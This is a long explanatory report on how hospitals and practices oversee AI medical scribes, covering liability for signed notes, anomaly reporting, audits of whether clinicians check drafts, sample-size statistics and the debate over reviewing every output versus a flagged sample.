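When an AI flags a scan that looks normal to the radiologist, agreeing with the AI is legally safer, even if the radiologist's own reading is better. If the radiologist overrules the flag and the patient turns out to have a bleed, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the AI flagged it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. If the radiologist follows a false flag, the patient may have an unnecessary scan, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors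 Notice* (2026) reports that Grayson Baird, who worked on the juror studies, sees radiologists already under growing pressure not to disagree with AI. This could lead to more unneeded imaging and biopsies.

With an AI scribe, the incentives mostly favour checking. A doctor who corrects a dose leaves an accurate note, and nobody can use the correction as proof of negligence. Deletions are more awkward if the system keeps the original draft. Suppose the draft reads "reports chest pain" but the patient had denied it, so the doctor removes the sentence. If the patient has a heart attack a month later, it will look as if the doctor deleted a real symptom. The practice can reduce this worry by letting doctors record a brief reason, such as "patient denied chest pain".

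Sterner warnings about liability won't make doctors check notes carefully when they don't have time. A doctor with 15 unsigned notes at the end of a session still has to sign them unread, stay late or stop using the scribe.

An employer can encourage checking by judging doctors on whether they checked, and by treating a missed error differently from a skipped check. An employer that punished every missed error would have punished all but one of the doctors in Biro's simulation, including any who read carefully.

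### A wrong dose in a signed note

Suppose the dizzy patient's doctor signs the draft that says "Continue ramipril 5 mg", although the new prescription is for 2.5 mg. The practice's software copies the sentence into a referral letter. Three weeks later, a hospital specialist reads the letter, assumes that the 2.5 mg tablets are a mistake and raises the dose back to 5 mg, and the patient faints and breaks his wrist.

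The doctor had to check the note, which under the specimen standard meant comparing every changed dose with the new prescription. That comparison would have exposed the error in seconds.

The signature alone doesn't show who should answer to the employer. If the software's log shows that the doctor signed 12 notes in two minutes during time set aside for checking, the doctor has to explain why. If a manager had filled that time with patients, the manager has to answer as well. The doctor should have left the note unsigned, but the practice had made that difficult. If the practice's written rule required doctors to compare doses with the existing medication list, and that list still showed 5 mg, the doctor may have followed the rule exactly. In that case, the person who approved the rule has more to explain. If two colleagues had reported the same kind of error after a software update, the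 practice should ask who received their reports and whether the vendor knew.

| Who | What they had to do | Evidence that they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Read the draft, compare the changed dose with the new prescription, and correct it before signing | The original draft beside the signed note; a log of when the doctor opened the draft and the prescription |
| Department or practice | Set a workable standard, train the doctor, protect time for checking and make the prescription easy to see | The written standard and its date; training results; the appointment book for that day |
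| Safety officer | List "wrong dose in the note" as a hazard, test whether the check catches it, and act on earlier reports | The hazard log; results from the pilot and from seeded errors; replies to reports |
| Vendor | Disclose known errors and how it measured them, announce updates, and investigate faults | The contract; test reports; release notes; the software version in use that day; correspondence about the fault |

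The log in the first row can show that a doctor skipped the check, but it can't prove that a doctor did it well.

Legal liability requires a separate analysis. Under American and German law, as Tacconelli and colleagues summarise it, the patient must generally prove that someone owed him a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The doctor clearly owed him that duty. A court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the dose error, and the practice's own standard could become evidence for either side. It would count against a doctor who ignored it, and also against a practice that required two minutes of checking per note but gave doctors no time to do it.

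Causation is less clear, because the specialist could also have stopped the error. The patient's tablets did not match the letter, and a call to the practice would have resolved the discrepancy.

In many countries, an employer must compensate patients for its employees' negligence at work, so the practice may have to pay even if it did everything in the table. Whether the patient or the practice can recover money from the vendor depends on national product-liability law and on the contract. Before buying a scribe, a practice should ask a lawyer about any clause that makes the user responsible for all output, because it could leave the practice paying for a fault it could not have prevented.

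This case is unusually easy to reconstruct because the new prescription shows what the doctor intended. If the doctor had instead told the patient to halve his existing tablets, and the practice had deleted the recording after sign-off, the only evidence against the draft would be the doctor's and patient's memories.

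## Getting clinicians to report anomalies

A doctor opens the dizzy patient's draft, sees "Continue ramipril 5 mg", changes the dose to 2.5 mg and signs. The check has worked for this patient, but a colleague may get the same error an hour later, and neither the practice nor the vendor knows that the AI scribe is confusing old doses with new ones. They can learn this from an anomaly report, in which a clinician tells them that an AI tool produced something wrong or unexpected, whether or not it harmed a patient.

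### Why a corrected draft leaves no trace

Once a doctor has corrected an AI tool's draft, the task is finished, and reporting the error takes extra time and mostly benefits other people. The software may record the correction, but that helps only if someone looks at the log. In *Healthcare AI's next challenge isn't adoption. It's reliability*, Bari describes a health system that was deciding whether to renew its contract for a decision-support tool. Physicians had reversed more than 40% of the tool's recommendations over six months. The reversals were in the log, but nobody had flagged them. Bari works for an AI company and doesn't name the health system, so this is only an anecdote, but any hospital can check whether someone reads its logs.

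Some clinicians also see no reason to report an error they have fixed. A general practitioner commenting on Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* (2025) said he wouldn't report himself for a slip in his own first draft and asked why AI should be different. His objection is reasonable for a single misheard word. But unlike a doctor's slip, a software fault can affect every doctor who uses that version, and the vendor may be able to fix it for all of them.

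### What to report and what simply to correct

Atiku found that official guidance on AI scribes rarely specifies when an omission, a hallucination, a reversed negation or a repeated correction becomes reportable. The MHRA defines an adverse incident with a device as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. According to Pulse, the MHRA also strongly encouraged doctors to report all suspected inaccuracies, which is hardly practical when so many drafts contain one. AHRQ advises hospitals to decide for themselves what counts as an AI-related safety event.

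A practice can define an anomaly as an error that could have changed the patient's care if nobody had corrected it. For any other error, the doctor should just correct the draft. The right response to an anomaly depends mainly on how far the error got before someone caught it.

| What happened | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The error contributed to harm | A specialist relies on the wrong dose, and the patient faints | Phone the safety officer and file a full report the same day |
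| A signed error came close to causing harm | A pharmacist queries the dose before the patient takes it | File a full report the same day |
| The doctor caught a serious error in the draft | The doctor corrects the dose before signing | Correct it and flag it with one click |
| The same error keeps returning | A third telephone consultation this month with an invented examination | Flag it and add a sentence |
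| The output changed after an update | Allergies no longer appear in the notes | Flag the first case, even if it seems minor |
| The error could not affect care | A misspelt street name or an awkward sentence | Correct it only |

Seeing the same error three times in a month is an arbitrary threshold, and one doctor may never reach it even if ten colleagues have each seen the error once. The safety officer should therefore look for patterns across all clinicians' flags.

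### Two thousand faulty drafts and ten reports

Suppose 100 clinicians at a hospital each receive about one seriously faulty draft a day, roughly the rate in the UC Davis pilot. In a month of 20 working days, they receive about 2,000. If the safety team gets ten reports, it learns of about 0.5% of the faulty drafts.

Clinicians can't report errors they miss. The earlier calculation of missed errors assumed that they read 70% of their drafts and notice the serious error in 80% of the faulty ones they read. At those rates, they notice about 1,120 serious errors a month and miss about 880. Ten reports would be 0.9% of the errors they notice. The missed errors are in signed notes, where only a later reader can find them, so the hospital should also accept reports from receptionists, pharmacists and outside specialists. It should accept them from patients too. AHRQ wants clinicians to encourage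 patients to speak up when a visit summary seems wrong.

National figures suggest that reporting rates are even lower. The MHRA collects reports of problems with medicines and devices through its Yellow Card scheme. The trade journal HSJ (2026) found that the scheme had received five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the start of May 2026, which is the number of seriously faulty drafts one doctor would receive in a working week at the UC Davis rate.

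### Why staff don't report

Hospital staff have explained in many surveys and interviews why they don't report incidents. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* groups the barriers into organisational culture, lack of time, and the limits of the reporting software. Fear of consequences and the lack of a no-blame culture were prominent barriers. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, includes focus groups with 52 staff of a mental health and community trust, who named lack of time as the biggest barrier. Many thought the main purpose of reports was to assign blame, and they were frustrated that so little changed afterwards.

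Telling staff how to report is unlikely to be enough. In *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, 308 nurses in Jordan scored 94.8% of the maximum for awareness of incident reporting but rated their own reporting at 2.23 out of 4. The barriers included worry about discipline and blame, and forgetting to report.

Clinicians may need particular encouragement to report near misses. *Incident and Adverse-Event Reporting in Undergraduate Dental Education*, a review of research on dental students, found that they were less consistent about reporting errors that had not harmed a patient. Most anomaly reports about AI drafts would involve errors like these. Clear procedures, feedback and a non-punitive culture made the dental students more willing to report errors.

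This research is mostly about what people say they do, and none of it concerns AI tools. It is still a reasonable guide to designing a reporting system, because a doctor with 15 unsigned notes has less time to report a corrected sentence than a nurse has to report a fall.

### Designing the report

Clinicians are more likely to report errors if they can do it from the screen where they sign the note. If a separate form takes five minutes, reporting all 1,120 errors they notice would take 93 hours a month, or almost an hour per clinician. A button that takes ten seconds would cut this to about three hours, or less than two minutes each. But a click gives the safety team little information, and some clinicians will press the button because they dislike the scribe's style. The hospital can therefore use the button for errors caught in drafts and keep the full form for errors that got into a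 signed note.

The software can supply most of the missing detail. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that AI incident reports should record the product and its version, the clinical setting, the input and output, how the user responded, what happened next and how serious it was. The button could attach the version, the original draft and the correction automatically. This would also spare staff from retyping information that other systems already held, which was one of the annoyances raised in the focus groups.

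The button should also stop the software from deleting the recording and transcript. Otherwise they may be deleted at sign-off, before the safety officer can check whether the scribe got the dose wrong in the transcript or in the summary. The practice would have to tell patients in advance that it might keep their recordings, as it would for audit.

Confidential reports are a better default than anonymous ones. The safety officer knows the reporter's name, but line managers and the vendor don't. In *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, 93 of 158 health workers at a Ugandan hospital (58.9%) said that managers' failure to keep reporters' names confidential discouraged prompt reporting. Anonymous reports protect staff who fear punishment, but a safety officer can't ask an anonymous reporter what the patient really said, or tell them what came of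 the report. In a practice with four doctors, colleagues will guess the name. Staff who distrust the safety officer should still be able to report anonymously, and the employer should promise not to discipline anyone for making a report.

A short list of categories makes reports easier to count. It could include hallucination, omission, reversed negation, wrong drug or dose, lost qualifier, and "different since the update". Reports still need an optional free-text line for unexpected problems. For example, the five Yellow Card reports included errors in saving files and concerns about patients' consent, which fit none of these categories. The safety officer should assign the final category, because managers interviewed for *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations* found that people often classify similar incidents inconsistently.

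Someone needs time to read the reports. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) found that this job often goes to unit managers with many other duties, some of whom compile the statistics by hand. If the 100 clinicians flagged a fifth of the errors they noticed, the safety team would receive about 11 flags a working day, which would take about 22 minutes to read at two minutes each. Reports of harm should trigger an immediate alert, as some of the interviewed managers wanted. A deputy should cover when the safety officer is away.

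### Replying to the reporter

In an American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians, described in TechTarget's *How health systems are building clinician trust in AI*, 88% considered a designated feedback channel critical to getting clinicians to adopt AI. This doesn't show how many would report an error, because physicians, like the Jordanian nurses, can value the channel and seldom use it.

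The reply should tell the reporter what happened. TechTarget reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who don't understand an AI suggestion get an explanation, and the informatics team then tries to make the tool more accurate or at least clearer. A practice could acknowledge every flag automatically, have a person answer serious reports within two working days, and send everyone a monthly list of its changes. These intervals are a matter of judgement. A prompt reply such as "the vendor has confirmed the fault, so keep checking doses" is more useful than a full analysis three months later. If the practice decides to do nothing, it should explain why.

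### One report from the clinic to the regulator

Suppose the vendor updates the scribe on a Monday. On Tuesday morning, a doctor corrects a draft that gives the old dose of ramipril and presses the button to flag the error. The safety officer reads the flag at lunchtime and finds two similar ones, both sent after the update.

The safety officer first has to find out whether anyone has signed a note with the same error. The officer searches for notes since Monday in which the dose differs from the new prescription, and finds one. The doctor who signed it corrects the record, phones the patient and warns the hospital that received the letter. The safety officer then asks all the doctors to compare every dose with the prescription and adds the fault to the hazard log. If the errors continue, the practice can go back to typed notes until the vendor fixes the scribe.

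The same afternoon, the vendor receives the version number, the time of the update and three examples without patients' names. It should try to reproduce the fault, tell the practice what it finds and warn its other customers. The contract should set a deadline for these steps, since the vendor may not have a legal duty to respond.

Whether the report also goes to a regulator depends on how the law classifies the product. Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the MHRA. NHS England says these include events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health, even if they did not. It also encourages organisations that use devices to report safety concerns to the manufacturer and through the Yellow Card scheme. In Scotland, NHS organisations report to Health Facilities Scotland instead, according to MHRA guidance last reviewed in January 2023.

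An ordinary scribe falls outside these rules because the MHRA doesn't class it as a device. But the examples in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) show that marketing can change a product's status. A scribe that only summarises is a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", and a disclaimer doesn't exempt a scribe that suggests diagnoses. Reporting duties can therefore differ between two scribes that work identically, so the safety officer should read the sales material as well as the manual.

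It is unclear what the MHRA will do with a Yellow Card report about a scribe that does not count as a medical device. The MHRA invites anyone to report a device, including software and AI, through the Yellow Card website. In May 2026, HSJ searched the website for the 23 scribe suppliers on NHS England's register and found only three. The MHRA pointed to a separate form and then added the other 20, but two months later it published the guidance that leaves most scribes outside device law. A practice can still send a report after serious harm, but the MHRA may not investigate it.

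The Royal College of Physicians objected that the decision could make risks harder to identify, and called for systems to detect harm. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates safety risks in English health care, has similar doubts. It announced an investigation in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* after finding signs that routes for reporting AI incidents were "not yet mature enough", and expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

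In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' offices are exempt, and individual clinicians may report voluntarily. American law excludes much administrative software from its definition of a device, so an AI scribe that only writes notes will usually fall outside this system.

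American hospitals can also report to patient safety organisations, which collect safety reports from health-care providers and analyse them in confidence. These organisations can accept reports about an ordinary AI scribe because they don't deal only with devices. The Joint Commission and CHAI encourage hospitals to send patient safety organisations confidential reports of AI incidents, according to the law firm Katten's *New Joint Commission guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. According to National Law Review, hospitals can also contribute to CHAI's Health AI Registry, which combines reports without identifying who sent them.

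| Route | Who reports | An ordinary scribe |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's safety team | Anyone who finds an error | Covered |
| The vendor | The safety officer | Covered, but the contract determines the response |
| Yellow Card (UK) | Anyone; device makers must report serious incidents | Not a device, so its maker has no such duty |
| FDA device reports (US) | Manufacturers and hospitals must; clinicians may | Usually outside the rules |
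| Patient safety organisation (US) | Health-care providers, voluntarily | Can be covered |
| Health AI Registry (US) | Health-care organisations, voluntarily | Can be covered |

Small practices have the most to gain from sharing reports. At the rates in the example, five doctors receive about 100 seriously faulty drafts a month and report one every two months, so they could use a faulty version for a long time without noticing a pattern. Hospitals' experience with electronic prescribing suggests that sharing won't happen by itself. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* found that hospitals often learned about safety problems through informal networks, so important lessons might not reach everyone. Practices that use the same scribe could agree to send their flags to one safety officer.

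### When more reports are good news

Reports of faulty drafts can rise even as the scribe improves, because the count also depends on how many of those drafts clinicians report. Suppose that an update halves the number of seriously faulty drafts from 2,000 to 1,000 a month, while a new button raises the share that clinicians report from 0.5% to 5%. The hospital then receives 50 reports a month instead of ten, and a manager may wrongly conclude that the scribe is getting worse. *Beyond the report* (2026), a study of maternity services, similarly warns against treating incident reports as a measure of the quality of care, because the reporting system, the culture and each person's sense of risk all affect them.

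More reports also make it easier to notice when something has changed. Suppose a fifth of reports concern doses, and an update doubles the number of dose errors. A hospital with ten reports a month would see dose reports rise from about two to four. If reports arrive independently, four or more would occur by chance in about one month in seven even without the update, so the safety officer could easily dismiss the increase. With 200 reports a month, dose reports would rise from about 40 to 80, which would almost never happen by chance.

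Some increases should worry the safety officer, such as a rise in reports involving harm, a rise in one type of error but not the others, or a jump in reports after an update when the reporting system hasn't changed. To interpret the figures, the hospital should record how many notes the scribe drafted and when the button, the training or the software changed. *From model failure to system harm* points out that studies of AI devices already on the market lack reliable figures for how often people used the devices, and often can't establish how much the AI contributed to an incident.

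Even a large number of reports gives a biased picture of the errors. Clinicians can report a fabricated examination as soon as they see it, but they can't report a patient's fall that both they and the scribe left out.

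## Auditing whether verification happens and revising the rule

Clinicians can report only the errors they notice, so a hospital or practice has to look for the rest itself. It also needs to know whether its doctors check drafts at all, and the easiest way to start is to ask them.

### What clinicians say they check

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Of the 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly for letters and discharge summaries. On average, these users estimated that they checked 70.3% of outputs line by line before using them. Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if it had entered the record.

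Users who trusted the output more checked less of it. The correlation was modest (ρ = −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1), and its 95% confidence interval, from −0.53 to −0.06, includes very weak correlations. Users who had encountered an error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who had not. Encountering an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also find more errors. Similarly, people who check little have few chances to find errors that would lower their trust. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations.

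The 70.3% is also self-reported, and few people will understate their own diligence. The survey covered one centre, and 40% of the invited staff responded. Most users worked with ChatGPT, a consumer chatbot, and only about one in five knew of any hospital guidance on using such tools. The survey therefore mostly shows how people check when they know of no rule, and gives little evidence of whether they follow one.

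A resident who reads every discharge summary and skims the translations could give the same answer as one who stops reading when tired. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish sensible choices about what to check from complacency. To tell them apart, an auditor needs evidence from the notes and the software.

### Signing times and edits

If the software logs when a doctor opens and signs each draft, the interval can show that the doctor did not read all of it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* suggests a minimum reading time. Twenty doctors used a scribe for 248 notes, and the researchers calculated that reading the 44,589 words it wrote would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds a note. A doctor who signs a draft of that length five seconds after first opening it has not read it all. The calculation assumes an average reading speed and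 allows no time for corrections. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues review, clinicians spent a mean of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

Longer intervals are much harder to interpret. A draft signed after four hours may have sat unopened until the doctor signed it. A doctor who reopens a draft and signs it quickly may have read it carefully with the patient earlier. The auditor should add up all the time the draft was on the screen and treat only impossibly short totals as evidence that the doctor didn't read it.

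Clinicians are likely to resent this measure more than the others because it times them individually, and some may evade it by leaving drafts open. The practice can publish its threshold and ask clinicians for an explanation before drawing conclusions, since the cause may be an overbooked clinic.

The share of words edited is just as easy to collect, and it at least shows that somebody worked on the text, but doctors edit for many reasons. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that they rewrite drafts to suit their specialty and to withstand scrutiny from billing staff and lawyers, and that some use the scribe only for the sections they trust. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that replacements added hedging words more often than they removed them. An added hedge might restore a "probably"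 that the scribe left out, or it might add caution that the doctor never expressed to the patient.

Differences between doctors, such as the wide range Taylor found at UC Davis, are therefore poor evidence of who checks. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified a group of heavy editors, 13.5% of the total, who were probably restructuring whole drafts. In the emergency department, the median note gained 50 words and lost none. The additions may have repaired omissions or been test results that nobody read aloud.

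A note may go unedited because it is correct, and an edited note may still contain an error, as in Biro's simulation. Doctors could also meet a target for edits by making trivial changes, such as replacing "reports" with "states".

Auditors can learn more from edits by sorting them. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, separates edits that most clinicians would make from those that reflect personal preference. Most clinicians would, for example, replace a vague admission diagnosis with the one the hospital established. If a department's corrections of doses and diagnoses fall by half in a month without a software update, the auditor should find out why. Doctors may accept this use of the data more readily, provided that it isn't also used to judge their writing style.

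*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, or how much the sent message differs from the draft, as a common measure for drafted replies to patients. It also found that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so a large edit distance may only mean that the clinician shortened the draft.

### Signed notes against recordings

A second clinician can compare the signed note with the recording to find remaining errors and omissions. This is the most direct measure of what reaches the record. The auditor also needs the original draft because, if the note has no errors, only the draft can show whether the doctor corrected it or it was sound and nobody read it.

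The result depends heavily on who does the reading and by what standard. When Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors that it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Human ratings vary too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice on a general scale of note quality, and there was almost no correlation between the two scores (0.07).

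Auditors should therefore answer narrow questions, such as whether the dose matches the prescription, rather than rate overall quality. Two auditors should read some of the same notes independently, and the definition of a serious error should stay the same between rounds. AI can help with part of the work. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. A person still has to listen for omissions, because Fox and colleagues found AI checkers unreliable at spotting them.

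Recordings can also mislead because they don't capture everything a doctor finds out. A doctor may examine a chest silently, or learn a dose from the patient's daughter by phone an hour later. The doctor should have a chance to respond before the auditor counts an error. This also makes the audit feel less like an inspection, which matters because a colleague is listening to what the doctor said in private to a patient.

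Sorin and Klang argue that researchers should follow errors after signing, into later notes, referrals and orders, and check whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. An auditor can do the same for each serious error. With the wrong ramipril dose, this would lead the auditor to the letter the hospital specialist relied on.

### Seeded errors

Planting errors in a test environment gives the clearest measure of detection, because the auditor knows exactly which errors are there. As with the training test, the results overstate everyday performance, so a group that finds only half of the planted errors is unlikely to do better at the end of a long clinic.

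The results measure a group's detection rate more precisely than one doctor's. A doctor who finds eight of ten errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If 20 doctors review five errors each and find 80 of the 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%, or somewhat wider because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The practice should therefore publish results for the group. It should also announce the tests in advance, or doctors will see them as a trap.

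Besides planting errors in draft notes to test the doctor, a practice can test the scribe with conversations containing details that scribes tend to mishandle. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 such consultations. In one, the doctor proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as applied. A practice can add conversations like this to the filmed consultations it runs through each update of the scribe.

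Seeded errors can also show how detection improves with more checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in AI-written briefs about companies and limited how many of the 12 figures in each brief an AI reviewer could look up. With one lookup, the reviewer caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. The experiment did not test clinicians, but a hospital could adapt the design by giving doctors time to compare two, four or six facts with a source, to see when extra comparisons stop finding more errors.

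### How many notes to read

Suppose a practice chooses 60 signed notes at random and an auditor finds no serious error in any of them. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of a clean sample of n notes is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, so the practice can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 5%. A shortcut is the rule of three, in which the upper limit for a sample with no errors is roughly three divided by the sample size, here 3 ÷ 60 = 5%.

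To rule out a rate of 1%, the practice needs a sample large enough that 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 notes without a single serious error. If the auditor finds one or two, the practice needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| Rate to rule out | Notes needed if none has a serious error | If one does | If two do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
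| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The practice must fix the sample size in advance, because an auditor who stops as soon as the figures look good will overstate the safety of the notes. The sample must also be random. Doctors can't choose which of their own notes are audited, and an auditor can't judge the other doctors from 60 notes by one careful doctor. If auditors catch only 80% of serious errors, they need about 373 notes in which they find no serious errors to rule out a serious error rate of 1%.

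At 15 minutes a note, an audit of 60 notes takes 15 hours and an audit of 299 takes 75. A small practice could read 25 a month and reach 300 in a year, but by then the vendor may have updated the scribe several times.

A sample of 60 notes is also a poor test of whether doctors follow the rule. On the earlier assumptions, 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, and doctors notice 80% of those errors in the drafts they read. If they read every draft, about 1.1% of signed notes will contain a serious error, and a sample of 60 will have none 53% of the time. If they skip 30% of the drafts, the rate rises to 2.3%, but the sample will have none 24% of the time. Signing times are better evidence of skipped drafts, and seeded errors are better evidence of weak checking. Anomaly reports are a second source of evidence, with the biases already described.

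### When to tighten, relax or suspend

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They divide the work into layers. In a practice, the doctor corrects each draft as it arrives, the safety officer looks for patterns and changes the tool or the way people work, and someone else enforces the law and the contract. They also warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible but lack the power to prevent harm. Their framework is a reasoned proposal from a research seminar, but the warning applies to any revision of the rule that gives doctors another field to check without giving them more time.

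The following criteria are a starting point for a practice:

| What the practice finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The vendor has updated the scribe | Tighten the check for everyone until test consultations and a first sample of notes reveal no new fault |
| Errors are more common in one group, such as patients who need an interpreter | Tighten the check for that group |
| Doctors find fewer seeded errors than last time | Look at time, training and the screen before adding more to check |
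| A large sample of drafts has almost no serious errors in one field | Relax the comparison for that field and keep auditing it |
| A serious fault returns after the vendor says it has fixed it | Suspend the scribe for the affected consultations |
| Checking a type of draft takes longer than writing the text | Stop using AI for that type |

A practice may not know when a vendor has updated the tool. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three scribes they tested and had to identify the notes by date. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce updates, and the auditor should record the date of every sampled note.

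Before relaxing a check, a practice needs evidence that the AI's drafts are accurate before doctors review them. Signed notes may be clean because doctors are correcting the errors, which would reach the record if the check were dropped. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes giving AI more authority in stages. It first only monitors and raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and eventually may take limited actions under continued supervision. Each step requires accumulated evidence that the system is reliable at the previous one.

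The rarer serious errors are, the more checking time it takes to catch one. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and checks detect 80% of them, as before, spending two minutes on each note means about 47 minutes of checking per error caught. Few people would call that too much to prevent a wrong dose or a missing allergy. If the vendor reduces the rate to 0.5%, catching one error takes 500 minutes, more than a working day, and a shorter check of the most dangerous fields is easier to defend. But the practice would need 598 drafts without a serious error to be confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

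*Counting the Bandages* makes a similar comparison for its company briefs. At an error rate of 5%, checking everything took 27 minutes and checking nothing would lose an expected 30, which implies that a missed error loses 600 minutes. Below a rate of 4.5%, the full check would take more time than it saved. A hospital can't as easily convert a missed allergy into minutes, because the patient could stop breathing. The comparison is more useful for appointment reminders and other drafts whose errors mostly waste time.

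When checking a tool's output takes longer than writing the text yourself, it makes sense to stop using the tool rather than stop checking. This may apply to AI-drafted replies to patients. The scoping review found that they saved time inconsistently, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that, according to the Dartmouth analysis, the drafts could add to doctors' editing work.

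### Every output or a sample?

Some researchers think hospitals should stop asking clinicians to review everything. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue that universal review leads to inattention, because even motivated people struggle to watch for rare errors for more than 30 minutes.

An alternative comes from Grow Therapy, an American company whose AI coach talks with patients between therapy sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations over about ten months. One AI model monitored each conversation for danger and could pause it and alert the therapist. A second model scored every conversation afterwards. Clinicians then read a selection, prioritizing safety events, low scores and unusually long conversations, plus a random sample of the rest. The clinicians found that the coach was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms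 to crisis services and tended to side with the patient in quarrels. The company adjusted the software to address both problems. Reviewers confirmed poor quality in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones.

Defenders of universal review reply that patient safety requires checking every note, since checking only a selection leaves the other patients unprotected. They add that doctors are liable for every note they sign, including those a program rated safe. NHS England and most other official bodies support universal review. Even Zabolotnii and colleagues, who favour concentrating on clinically critical findings, concede that physicians keep verifying everything because they are professionally and legally accountable.

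Inattentive review of every draft can still catch more errors than careful review of a sample. Doctors in Biro's simulation caught only a third of the errors, but a perfect reviewer checking a random fifth of the drafts would catch only about a fifth. Selective review does better only if the software flags enough of the poor outputs. If poor outputs are four times as common among flagged outputs as among unflagged ones, as at Grow Therapy, then flagging 20% of outputs captures half of the poor ones, and a careful reviewer could catch a larger share than the doctors in the simulation did. Flagging 10% captures only 31%, so even a perfect reviewer would do slightly worse than those doctors. Scult and colleagues don't report what share of conversations their software flagged or how many poor ones it missed, and they did not compare their system with universal review.

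Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research, so they also have an interest in the answer. Reading every conversation, at five minutes each, would have taken clinicians about 29,000 hours. Zabolotnii and colleagues all list healthPrecision, in New York, as an affiliation. These ties don't make either argument wrong, but the company that would pay for the review should not be the only one to measure whether less review is safe.

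Vendors' tests of AI scribes raise the same problem. In one vendor's preprint, which Fox and colleagues cite, an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians flagged errors in 6.2%. A buyer who saw only the lower figure might think it was safe to check notes less strictly. Fox and colleagues note that none of the vendor evaluations they cite publishes the instrument used to produce its numbers.

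The argument for sampling is also weaker for scribe notes than for coaching. Nobody else was present when the coach talked to a patient, and waiting for a clinician to approve each reply would defeat the coach's purpose. The doctor who reads a scribe's note was in the room, and each additional doctor has time to read the notes they add. For now, it remains safer to read every note in full and make the named comparisons, as the specimen standard requires.

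A hospital that wants to try flagged review can first run it alongside full reading. For several months, doctors would check every draft as before while the software flagged doubtful ones. Auditors would then compare a random sample of unflagged drafts with the recordings and count the serious errors. To rule out a serious error rate of 1% among unflagged drafts, the hospital would need to sample at least 299 of them.
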